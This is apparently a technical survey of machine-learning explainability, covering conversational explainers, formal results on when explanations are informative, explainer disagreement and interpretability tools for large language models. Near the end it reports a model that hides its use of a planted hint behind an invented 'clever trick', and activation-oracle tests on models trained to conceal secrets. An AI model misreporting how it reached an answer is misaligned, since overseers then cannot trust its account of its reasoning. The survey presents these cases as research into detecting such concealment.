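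An auditor who suspects the bank of discrimination should choose the questions, because a bank that writes its own summary can leave out the awkward ones. The auditor can use random queries to uncover rules that nobody suspects and targeted queries to test specific suspicions. The bank's summary may still suggest where to look.

A summary suits a regulator deciding whether to approve a bank's model, because there is no rejected applicant to ask about yet. The regulator can read the whole summary, compare it with the one for the previous version, and later hold the bank to it. Because averages can hide rules that the model rarely applies, the regulator should also require separate results for small groups and the right to run its own queries.

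### TalkToModel

Developers and auditors need to move between single cases and groups, which usually means writing code or finding the right page of a dashboard. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system that lets users type questions instead. It works with any classifier for tabular data.

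Suppose a doctor asks a diabetes model what would happen to its predictions for patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10. TalkToModel

1. uses a language model to translate the question into commands, here to select patients over 30, add 10 to their body mass index, and predict;
2. runs the commands on the data and the diabetes model;
3. puts the results into a prewritten sentence.

In this example, the share of these patients whom the model predicts to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The doctor can ask about one patient, or ask "what do you predict for them?", in which case TalkToModel looks up which group the conversation was about. The language model translates questions into commands and never writes the numbers, so it can't make them up, but it can produce the wrong commands. The best version produced exactly the expected commands for 64% to 77% of the questions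 that people had reworded, depending on the dataset.

TalkToModel also chooses the explainer. It runs KernelSHAP and four versions of LIME with different neighbourhood widths, makes small random changes to the features each ranks highest, and selects the explanation whose top features change the prediction most. This saves users a decision they may be unable to make, but it favours features where a small change alters the prediction. If a tree tests whether income is above $40,000, small changes to an income of $90,000 have no effect, even though income may have been essential to the approval. The choice of explainer can also differ between cases, so the attributions for two patients may come from different methods and not be comparable.

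Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular open-source dashboard. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with at least graduate-level training. Each person answered five questions with each tool about a boosted-tree model that predicts diabetes.

| | Healthcare workers | Machine-learning participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found TalkToModel easier to use | 82% | 85% |
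| Would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future | 73% | 54% |
| Questions answered: TalkToModel | 86.2% | 93.9% |
| Questions answered: dashboard | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Correct, among those answered: TalkToModel | 91.8% | 100% |
| Correct, among those answered: dashboard | 66.1% | 62.5% |

Healthcare workers got about 79% of questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, with unanswered questions counted as wrong. The median time per question fell from 159 seconds to 76. The 85% represents only 11 people, and one of the machine-learning participants said they would almost always rather look at the data themselves.

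Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for an individual prediction. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, found a similar problem in a very small study of a heart disease model. Five people with healthcare backgrounds used a chat tool and a dashboard that offered the same explainers. Asked which feature mattered most for one patient, all five named the most important feature for the whole model when using the dashboard, while four of the five gave the right feature when using the chat tool. The dashboard showed local and global importance side by side, so its users had to work out which one the question was about. Still, the three people interviewed wanted a tool that combined the chat and the dashboard.

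These studies measured how well people could look up an answer while using the tool. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested what people had learned once the tool was gone. Their 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with the help of an additive model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone saw charts of the model's curves, along with either a chat assistant they could question or a fixed page of questions and answers. Afterwards, without either kind of help, the chat group answered 50% of questions about the model correctly and identified 34% of its weak spots, compared with 47% and 31% for the other group. Neither difference was significant, and many participants had made little use of the help.

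A chat tool may also make people too trusting. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found that a conversational explainer increased users' understanding and trust compared with a dashboard, but users relied too heavily on the AI system with both.

### GLARE

TalkToModel runs its explainers when a question arrives. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) instead computes local explanations for a whole collection of images in advance and stores them in a database that people can query in ordinary language. The system explains a network that classifies photographs of scenes. Each local explanation lists objects that are enough for the network to recognise the scene, such as a bed and a wall for a bedroom. Thousands of these rules would be hard to read, but a user can ask, for example, which objects appear together with sculptures in living rooms. A language model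 translates the question into SQL, a standard database query language, and the system returns statistics and example images. In this example, the objects that appeared most often with sculptures were walls, in 12 of 15 images, and sofas, in 9.

Vasu and Mangannavar trained the language model on 50,000 questions that a program generated from 24 templates. On 500 new questions from the same templates, its queries returned the correct result 95.2% of the time. A simple program that matches fixed word patterns scored 74.4%.

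"Correct" here means that the query returned the same result as a reference query on the same database. If a stored explanation misrepresents the network, both queries return the same false result and the answer still counts as correct. The 95.2% therefore measures how accurately questions were translated into queries, not whether the explanations are faithful to the network. The study had no human users, so it also didn't test whether people would ask questions like these or understand the answers.

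The system did much worse on 300 questions that departed from the training templates, answering only 35% correctly. It got 12% of informally worded questions right and none of the questions with a double negative. For questions that required SQL constructions absent from its training data, 99% of its queries ran but only 19.5% returned the correct result. The system falls back on the closest query it has learned, which Vasu and Mangannavar call "graceful degradation". This may be worse for users than an error message, since they get a plausible answer to a question they didn't ask.

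GLARE also has the blind spots of both approaches. A rare rule appears in the database only if the image collection includes cases it affects, and users find it only if they ask.

### Are questions about one case easier to compute?

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that whether a question is harder to answer about a whole model than about one case depends on the model. The paper extends Barceló and colleagues' analysis of sufficient reasons, again for models with yes-or-no features. A set of features is globally sufficient if knowing their values is enough to work out the decision for every possible applicant.

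| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set, one case | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set, all cases | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature in no minimal sufficient set? One case | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this feature in no minimal sufficient set? All cases | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
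| Can changing this feature alone reverse the decision? One case | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Can changing this feature alone reverse the decision? All cases | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |

As before, only the polynomial questions have known fast algorithms, and the Σ₂ᵖ-complete and Π₂ᵖ-complete ones are probably the hardest.

For trees and neural networks, it is easier to find the smallest set of features that is sufficient for all cases than the smallest set that is sufficient for one case. At the bank that accepts applicants with either a house or both a guarantor and a steady job, an applicant with all three has two minimal reasons: the house alone, or the guarantor and job together. A larger model can have exponentially many such reasons to compare. But Bassan and colleagues proved that a model has only one minimal globally sufficient set, which for the bank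 is house, guarantor and job. An algorithm can find this set by starting with all the features and removing each one that isn't needed, in any order. For a tree, it can test whether a set is sufficient by checking that any two leaves with different decisions conflict on at least one feature in the set.

For linear models the reverse is true, and a single decision is easier to explain than the model as a whole. To explain one applicant's decision, an algorithm can sort the points that each feature contributes. To cover all applicants, it must determine whether a feature could ever change anyone's decision. On a scorecard that requires 6 points, a savings account worth 1 point matters only if some combination of the other items adds up to exactly 5. Finding such a combination is the subset sum problem, which is hard when there are many large, irregular weights. As with counting, it is easy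 when the weights are small whole numbers.

A globally sufficient set is often not worth having, because it must include every feature that could change even one possible decision. For the bank's 23 features, it may well be all 23. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore study a looser version, in which a set S is sufficient if

average over applicants x of P( f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S ) ≥ δ.

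Here z is a random applicant and δ is a threshold, such as 95%. This average never falls when S gains a feature, but the probability for a single applicant can fall. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a house or a job. Half of all applicants have a house and, independently, half have a job. The bank approves a homeowner without a job. If no features are fixed, a random applicant gets the same decision as this homeowner 75% of the time. If we fix "no job", this drops to 50%. But averaged over all applicants, fixing whether they have a job raises the probability of the same decision from 62.5% to 75%.

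Adding a feature never lowers the average, so an algorithm can remove features one at a time until any further removal would take the average below δ. The remaining set is certain to have no unneeded features. On a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The same task for a single case is NP-hard for neural networks and for combinations of trees.

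The result depends on the dataset. If no two applicants have exactly the same income, income alone identifies each record and counts as sufficient, so the bank would first have to group incomes into ranges. Like other summaries, the average can also hide large effects on a few applicants. With a threshold of 95%, the set could leave out the postcode, even though it lowers the score by 0.40 points for 1% of applicants.

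### When a later answer overturns an earlier one

Someone who questions an explainer repeatedly may get conflicting answers. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022) analyse this problem in *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, using an example that is easy to adapt to lending. Suppose a loan officer asks about an approved applicant and gets the rule "approve if income is above $30,000". The officer then asks about someone who earns $60,000 and has five late payments. The rule implies approval, but the model refuses, and the new explanation is "refuse if income is above $30,000 and there are more than three late payments".

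Here the officer has to withdraw a conclusion after learning something new, which logicians call non-monotonic reasoning. In classical logic, a conclusion still follows when one adds premises. Paulino-Passos and Toni suggest giving priority to the more specific rule. Everyone who satisfies the second rule also satisfies the first, so the second is more specific and the officer follows it whenever both apply. If the second rule were only to refuse anyone with more than three late payments, neither rule would be more specific, and a cautious officer would draw no conclusion about people who satisfy both.

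An explanation can change the officer's expectations even if the model does what the officer expected. Suppose the second applicant earns $60,000, has a steady job, and is approved, but the explanation gives two rules: approve applicants who earn over $50,000 if they have a steady job, and refuse them if they don't. The officer would previously have expected the bank to approve someone with the same income but no steady job, and must now expect a refusal. Paulino-Passos and Toni suspect that this kind of reversal is especially troublesome for users, but they leave open which explainers cause it and how people react.

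Anchors can conflict in this way because a rule with 95% precision allows exceptions, and the officer may ask about one of them next. A surrogate tree's rules are always consistent with each other because every applicant reaches exactly one leaf, but the tree's predictions can differ from the model's.

Conflicts between explanations may be useful evidence for an auditor. Merrer and Trédan, cited by Paulino-Passos and Toni, argue that a company can always hide its use of a protected feature in a single explanation, but that an auditor who asks about many cases may find inconsistencies that expose it. A dishonest company could respond with an explainer that records earlier questions and keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

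## When does an explanation reveal anything about the model?

Suppose Nora asks why the bank refused her, and a program answers, "Because the model gave you a score of 0.64." The answer is faithful, since the model did compute 0.64, but it is useless to Nora if she already knows her score. Günther and colleagues call such answers tautological and use them to show that faithfulness is not enough. They also want an explanation to be informative, meaning that it narrows down how the model can behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does.

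Other inputs matter because people draw conclusions about them from an explanation of one input. If Nora learns that her debt ratio lowered her score, she will probably expect a lower ratio to raise the score. That expectation is about an application she hasn't made yet, and a faithful explanation of her actual application may not support it.

### Which models can an explanation rule out?

Günther and colleagues start from a class of functions F, which contains every model that the person receiving the explanation considers possible. If Nora knows only that the bank uses a decision tree, F contains all decision trees. For the bank's model f and her application x₀, they define two smaller sets:

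F_predict = { g in F such that g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

F_explain = { g in F_predict such that g and f have the same explanation at x₀ }

F_predict contains every tree that gives Nora 0.64. F_explain contains only those that would also have produced her explanation. To compare the sets, Günther and colleagues draw a random sample of other inputs and look at the outputs that the trees in each set can produce on it.

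Suppose we sample three other applicants and consider only whether the bank's model approves each one. Before Nora gets an explanation, the model could approve any combination of the three, so there are eight possibilities. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which it rules out at least one combination. It is uninformative if it leaves every combination possible for practically every sample, whatever the sample size.

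Almost any explanation would pass the simpler test of whether F_explain is smaller than F_predict. For example, a tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its slope is zero except where the tree splits. If an explainer reports a slope of zero at Nora's income of $40,000, this rules out only trees that split at exactly $40,000. The model could still be a tree that splits at $39,999.99, which would treat the applicants in a typical sample the same way as one that splits at $40,000, so Nora has learned nothing she could use.

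The result also depends on what the recipient already knows. A slope is uninformative if F is so large that the slope rules nothing out, or so small that every function in F has the same slope.

### A linear function with tiny wiggles

A gradient explanation lists the slope of the model's output for each feature at one input. If Nora knows the model is linear, her score and the gradient determine the whole model, so the explanation is as informative as it could be.

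Now suppose she knows only that the model stays very close to a linear function. Take the one-feature model

f(x) = 0.4 + 0.1x,

and an applicant with x = 2, who scores 0.6. We can add a small wiggle:

g(x) = 0.4 + 0.1x − 0.001 × sin(200 × (x − 2)).

The applicant still scores 0.6, and the two models never differ by more than 0.001. But the wiggle has a slope of −0.2 at x = 2, which changes the slope there from +0.1 in f to −0.1 in g. An explainer would report that increasing x lowers the score, although any meaningful increase in x raises it.

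The proof that such gradients are uninformative uses the same trick. In a random sample from continuous data, no other applicant falls exactly on x₀, so we can add a wiggle to the model that gives it any gradient we like at x₀ and fades out before the nearest applicant. This doesn't change the model's outputs on the sample, so the gradient doesn't rule out any set of outputs there.

Limiting the slope doesn't make gradients informative, because a wiggle can be lower and faster. With 0.0001 × sin(2000 × (x − 2)), the wiggle is ten times lower but just as steep. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if there is also a limit on curvature, which is how quickly the slope can change. Gradients are also informative for polynomials if the degree and the coefficients have known limits.

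The explainer can also supply the missing limit itself. Suppose it reports that Nora's score rises by 0.010 per extra $1,000 of income and that, within $5,000 of her income, this slope changes by at most 0.001 per $1,000. A raise of $4,000 must then add between 0.032 and 0.048 to her score:

4 × 0.010 ± 0.001 × 4² / 2.

The slope alone would guarantee nothing about the raise. But someone has to establish the limit, and testing a black box at a finite number of points can't do that.

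### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for other explainers. As before, a "weak" counterfactual is any input that gets a different decision, and a "strong" counterfactual is the closest such input.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function with limits on its slope and curvature |
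| SHAP (marginal version) | A tree of any depth, or an additive model made of such trees | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | | A tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Strong counterfactual | | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

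In a model with two features, income and debt, Nora's SHAP values depend on her score, the overall average score, the average score when her exact income is combined with other people's debts, and the average score when her exact debt is combined with other people's incomes. If the features are continuous, nobody in a random sample has exactly her income or her debt. A deep enough tree can therefore put thin strips around her two values and set the outputs there to produce any given attributions, whatever scores it gives the people in the sample.

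This happens even with additive models, where SHAP does what its users hope for. For each feature, SHAP returns the height of the feature's curve at Nora's value minus the curve's average height. But if the curve is a tree of unlimited depth, it can jump to a different height at a value very close to hers.

Some models divide each feature into a fixed number of intervals and assign one constant output to each combination of intervals. SHAP is informative about these models as long as applicants occur in every combination. If two features always move together, many combinations contain no applicants. The model's output for those combinations can be anything, and marginal SHAP uses it, so the attributions can become uninformative. This is a formal version of the problem with impossible cases, such as pregnant men.

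If an anchor has 96% precision, the model can make a different prediction for 4% of the cases that satisfy its rule. A deep tree can put a tiny leaf around each sampled applicant and predict differently for all of them without lowering the precision. An anchor with 100% precision is informative because the model must make the same prediction for every case that satisfies the rule.

The result for imperfect anchors is less damaging than it sounds, because the definition counts only what an explanation excludes with certainty. If a refusal rule's true precision is 96%, the chance that ten randomly chosen applicants who satisfy it are all exceptions is 0.04¹⁰, or about one in a hundred trillion. A bank could reasonably ignore that possibility, but under the definition the rule hasn't excluded it. Günther and colleagues leave an account based on high probability to future research.

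**Counterfactuals.** A weak counterfactual describes only one application, and it is uninformative because a sufficiently complex model could give any score to the others. It becomes more useful if there is a limit on how fast the score can change and the bank also reports that application's score. Suppose Nora would score 0.72 with a debt ratio of 30%, and the score can't change by more than 0.01 per percentage point. Approval requires more than 0.70, so she would also be approved with any ratio above 28% and below 32%, which gives her some room for error when she pays down her debt.

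### How much the theorems prove

Even many explanations together can fail to reveal a complex model. Günther and colleagues prove this for any finite number of gradients, SHAP values or weak counterfactuals, and for imperfect anchors that don't overlap. This is because one can change the model separately around each explained input. An auditor with a thousand SHAP explanations therefore can't rule out any behaviour on new applicants with certainty, unless they know something about the model's complexity.

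"Informative" is also a very low bar. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so if one gives Nora her score, the others can give seven other applicants any seven scores. A weak counterfactual uses up another leaf, which rules out some combinations of those seven scores. The counterfactual is therefore informative, but Nora would struggle to use the information. The proof for SHAP relies on samples large enough to use up all the leaves, which for a depth of 20 means about a million applicants.

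The theorems cover local explanations of models that use tabular data, and don't apply directly to text or images. They don't prove that explanations of a particular model are useless. The bank knows how deep its trees are, and could publish the depth along with its explanations. Günther and colleagues recommend giving recipients this kind of information, and accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. Companies can manipulate explanations deliberately, but the theorems apply even to a company that is honest and computes everything exactly.

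These results support part of Rudin's case against explaining black boxes, since their guarantees are strongest for models that are already fairly simple. But a limit on curvature or depth doesn't make a model readable. A tree of depth 12 can have 4,096 leaves, so a model can be simple enough for informative explanations and still too large to read.

### Attributions that do no better than guessing

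An explanation can be informative without answering the question someone has. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies two questions that people often try to answer with attributions: whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depends on the feature at all near the given input.

The theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear. Complete attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a chosen set of comparison inputs. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, linear attributions treat each feature separately. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a straight path from a comparison input to the actual one.

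The difficulty is easiest to see in a model with one feature. A complete attribution must then equal the output minus the average output, which contains no information about the slope. Take

f(x) = x² − x

and an input of x = 1. Suppose that x averages 0 over the comparison inputs and x² averages 0.6. The model's output is 0 and its average output is 0.6, so the attribution is −0.6. But the slope at x = 1 is +1, so someone who lowered x because of its negative attribution would lower the output further. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a family of similar functions with a randomly drawn coefficient, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

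For richer classes of models, they treat the problem as a statistical test. Specificity is the test's success rate when the model has one behaviour, such as an output that rises with income. Sensitivity is its success rate when the model has the opposite behaviour. Any test that uses only complete and linear attributions satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no such test can guarantee better results than random guessing. The theorem requires only that the class includes certain piecewise linear functions, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. However, it measures success on the least favourable model in the class, which training might rarely produce.

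Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, ten on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, probably because both questions concern the model's behaviour close to the input. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. The image test was hard because it treated single pixels as features, whereas people usually look at whole regions.

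The theorem still holds if there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change. This is consistent with the finding that SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, because SHAP can rule out some behaviours of a model without ruling out the one a person is asking about.

Running the model repeatedly is a more reliable way to answer such questions. Suppose we want to know whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature rises by up to δ, and the output can't change faster than L per unit. If we try n random values of the feature, we detect a real dependence with a probability of at least

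1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detecting that the model depends on the feature. A run that finds a change proves this dependence, so there are no false alarms. But the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

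Grouping features may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions that contain a single group of correlated features, but that attributions to whole groups can succeed.

### When explainers disagree

People who don't know which explainer to trust often run several. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explainers. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They expected the methods to give the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, but they accepted different numbers because LIME and SHAP use different scales.

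Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. Suppose one explainer ranks Nora's top three features as debt ratio, late payments and account age, and another ranks them as debt ratio, account age and income. The lists share two of three features, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Only the debt ratio has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 0.33. If the explainers also give account age opposite signs, their sign agreement is 0.33. A fourth measure counts only shared features with the same position and sign, and the last two compare how the explainers order a set of features that the user selects.

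They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients:

- On the COMPAS data, which have seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants.
- Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features. It was also as strong or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression.
- On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
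- On photographs divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When gradient methods ranked single pixels, the correlation between two of them was only 0.001.

Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. Suppose a bank uses the linear model

score = −2 × debt − 1 × late payments,

and an applicant has average debt and three more late payments than average. The gradient is −2 for debt and −1 for late payments, so debt ranks first. SHAP attributes 0 to debt and −3 to late payments, so late payments rank first. Both are correct, because the gradient describes what would happen if a feature changed, and SHAP describes how this applicant differs from the average.

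The experiments fit this account. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. But the methods that use gradients alone disagreed with those that also use feature values. Some of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues measured therefore comes from comparing answers to different questions, and their measures can't separate it from error.

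Agreement between explainers doesn't prove that their explanations are right. LIME and KernelSHAP work in much the same way, so they could easily make the same mistakes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explainers agree about them. This spares users from conflicting explanations, but someone would still have to check that the explanations are faithful.

Few practitioners have a good way to settle such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations of the same COMPAS prediction to people from universities and companies. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. It would help to start from the question, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, and then choose the method that answers it.

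### Tests with known answers

Researchers can measure faithfulness directly if they already know which features a model uses. LIME's inventors trained logistic regressions and decision trees on two collections of product reviews, limited each model to at most ten words for any one review, and then counted how many of those words appeared in LIME's explanations. LIME found more than 90% of them for both kinds of model on both collections. A simpler method, which removes one word at a time, did much worse on the trees because removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged.

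This test has an unavoidable weakness. Researchers know the right answer only because the models are simple, and the theorems suggest that explanations work best for simple models. The test also checked only which words LIME listed, not whether their weights were accurate.

Another test by LIME's inventors also covered more complex models. They labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, removed them from each review and recorded whether the prediction changed. A simulated user then had to work out from the explanation alone which predictions would change. The simulated user did better with LIME than with three alternatives for every model tested, including a random forest with 1,000 trees. The test covered only the effect of removing untrustworthy words, but that effect is relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a prediction.

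In both tests, the user already knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user does not. They added spurious cues, which predict the answer without having a meaningful connection to it, to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. In one case they put a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. The other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

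To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of the images switched to the class associated with the cue, they counted the network as spurious. If fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class, they counted it as normal. They then compared explanations of the two kinds of network:

- If the user knew about the cue and inspected images that contained it, attributions could reveal visible cues such as the tag. They worked less well for the blurred background.
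- If the user didn't know about the cue and saw only images without it, none of the methods could reliably tell a spurious network from a normal one.
- Attributions sometimes highlighted the cue even in networks that didn't rely on it, which could lead a developer to reject a sound model.

An attribution map can only highlight what is in the image. If a model relies on a tag that appears in some X-rays, a developer who inspects a hundred X-rays without the tag may never discover the problem. Similarly, an auditor may never ask about the one postcode that a bank's model penalises. The problem was easier to find in the famous classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, because the snow was visible in the pictures people inspected.

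Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without a warning about possible cues, none of the three types of explanation helped people recognise the faulty classifiers. With a warning, only one type helped, and only for visible cues. That type measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user has chosen, such as "stripes", so the user must already suspect that stripes matter.

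*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explainers on unknown cues and argues, more optimistically, that some may be able to detect them. For now, explanations seem better suited to confirming that a model relies on a suspected cue than to revealing one nobody suspected.

*Position* (Karimi, 2026) argues that a correct explanation exists even outside such experiments, where researchers often say that nobody knows what it is. In Karimi's view, it is hard to find because it lies in the causal relationships of the system that people are asking about. To learn what its model would do with a lower debt ratio, the bank can test the model directly, since the model is the system in question. But whether Nora would be more likely to repay with less debt depends on a system that includes her finances, so no experiment on the model alone can answer it. Karimi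 proves that the true causal model is enough to answer both kinds of question, under assumptions such as no unmeasured common causes. Disagreement between explainers would remain until someone found that model.

### What new methods should have to show

Many researchers and practitioners don't test explanations thoroughly. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the claims in 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a study with users. These figures are approximate, since the language model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample.

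In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainers, fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. More respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to use than because rigorous research supported it. Even so, about three quarters said explainers had helped them at least moderately.

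Moshkovitz and colleagues propose five questions for any paper on explainability:

1. Does it define precisely what the explanation is for and who will use it? Counterfactuals do well here, since "the smallest change that reverses the decision" is a clear goal. "Human-understandable concepts" is not, unless the paper defines a concept.
2. Could an experiment prove its main claim wrong?
3. Does it test whether explanations match the model's behaviour, using tests that suit the stated goal? A plausible picture is not a test.
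4. Does it describe a concrete use? "Helps trust" is too vague.
5. Does it test the method with people in the setting where they would use it? If that isn't possible, an automatic measure will do, but only if someone has shown that it predicts how well people perform the task.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary for most purposes but rarely sufficient. A counterfactual in which Nora is ten years younger could match the model exactly, but she couldn't act on it. They concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five criteria, but they cite work that meets each one individually.

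## How do explainers work for large language models?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For every token it reads or writes, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers that later layers use to predict the next token. These numbers are called activations, and the list for one token at one layer is an activation vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights Meta has published, each vector has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens produces about 1.3 billion activations.

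Anyone can download this model and inspect every weight and activation, so it is technically a white-box model. But it isn't decomposable in Lipton's sense, because a single activation usually has no intuitive meaning. An engineer could print all 1.3 billion numbers and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

Asking the model how it reached an answer is easier but unreliable. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked a version of Llama-3.1-8B for prime numbers that it couldn't find unaided, such as the 9,973rd. They then put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut", and the model answered correctly. When they asked whether it had used any shortcuts, it tended to describe a clever mathematical trick instead of mentioning the hint.

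Researchers have therefore trained language models to translate activations into words. Three designs have attracted most of the recent work:

| | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Predictive concept decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it answer questions? | Yes | No, it describes a vector unprompted | Yes, using concepts it picked before the question arrived |
| What do developers train? | A copy of the model | Two copies, one to describe vectors and one to rebuild them | An encoder that picks concepts and a copy of the model that reads them |
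| What is the training signal? | Questions with known answers, and nearby text | How closely the rebuilt vector matches the original | The text that comes next, then questions with known answers |
| How do researchers check the output? | They hide secrets in test models | They edit descriptions, compare claims with the text and audit test models | They inspect the concepts behind an answer |

### Activation oracles

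An activation oracle is an on-demand explainer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from a copy of the model they wanted to explain, the target, plus a small set of extra trainable weights. To ask a question, they

1. run the target on a prompt and save the activation vectors from one layer;
2. write a prompt for the oracle that contains a placeholder for each vector and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?";
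3. add the saved vectors to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, near the start of its network;
4. let the oracle write an answer.

If h is the oracle's own vector at a placeholder and v is the saved one, step 3 replaces h with

h + |h| × v / |v|,

where |h| is the length of h. A saved vector four times as long as h shrinks to a quarter of its size before the addition, so vectors from different layers all arrive at a comparable strength.

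The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answered questions about instructions the target had received, such as what tone the target was using when a hidden instruction told it to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the largest group, about 600,000 examples, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones the vectors belonged to. This last kind needs no human labels, so developers can make as many examples as they like from ordinary text.

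Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on target models trained to hold a secret. In one test, the target gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, the target follows encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. The oracle also beat the earlier internal methods at identifying the gender a target had learned to assume for its user. On two of the three tasks, it did at least as well as the best method that used only prompts.

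A fourth test used models trained on a narrow kind of harmful content, such as risky financial advice. The oracle and a specialised method both scored 2 out of 5, which corresponds to identifying the subject of the training but not reporting that something is wrong with the model.

The prompts didn't contain the secrets, so the oracle must have extracted some of them from the activations. Still, it failed to name the secret word almost four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that its guesses are often wrong and that it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. The oracle is also a black box, so its answer doesn't explain how it was derived from the activations.

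### Natural language autoencoders

The user of an oracle has to know what to ask, but a natural language autoencoder describes an activation vector without being given a question. Its description is closer to a summary, though it covers only one point in one text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

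It uses two copies of the target. The verbalizer turns a vector h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. At each training step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to rebuild the original vectors from these descriptions. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

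FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − mean vector|²).

If always guessing the mean vector gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Anthropic's autoencoders reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

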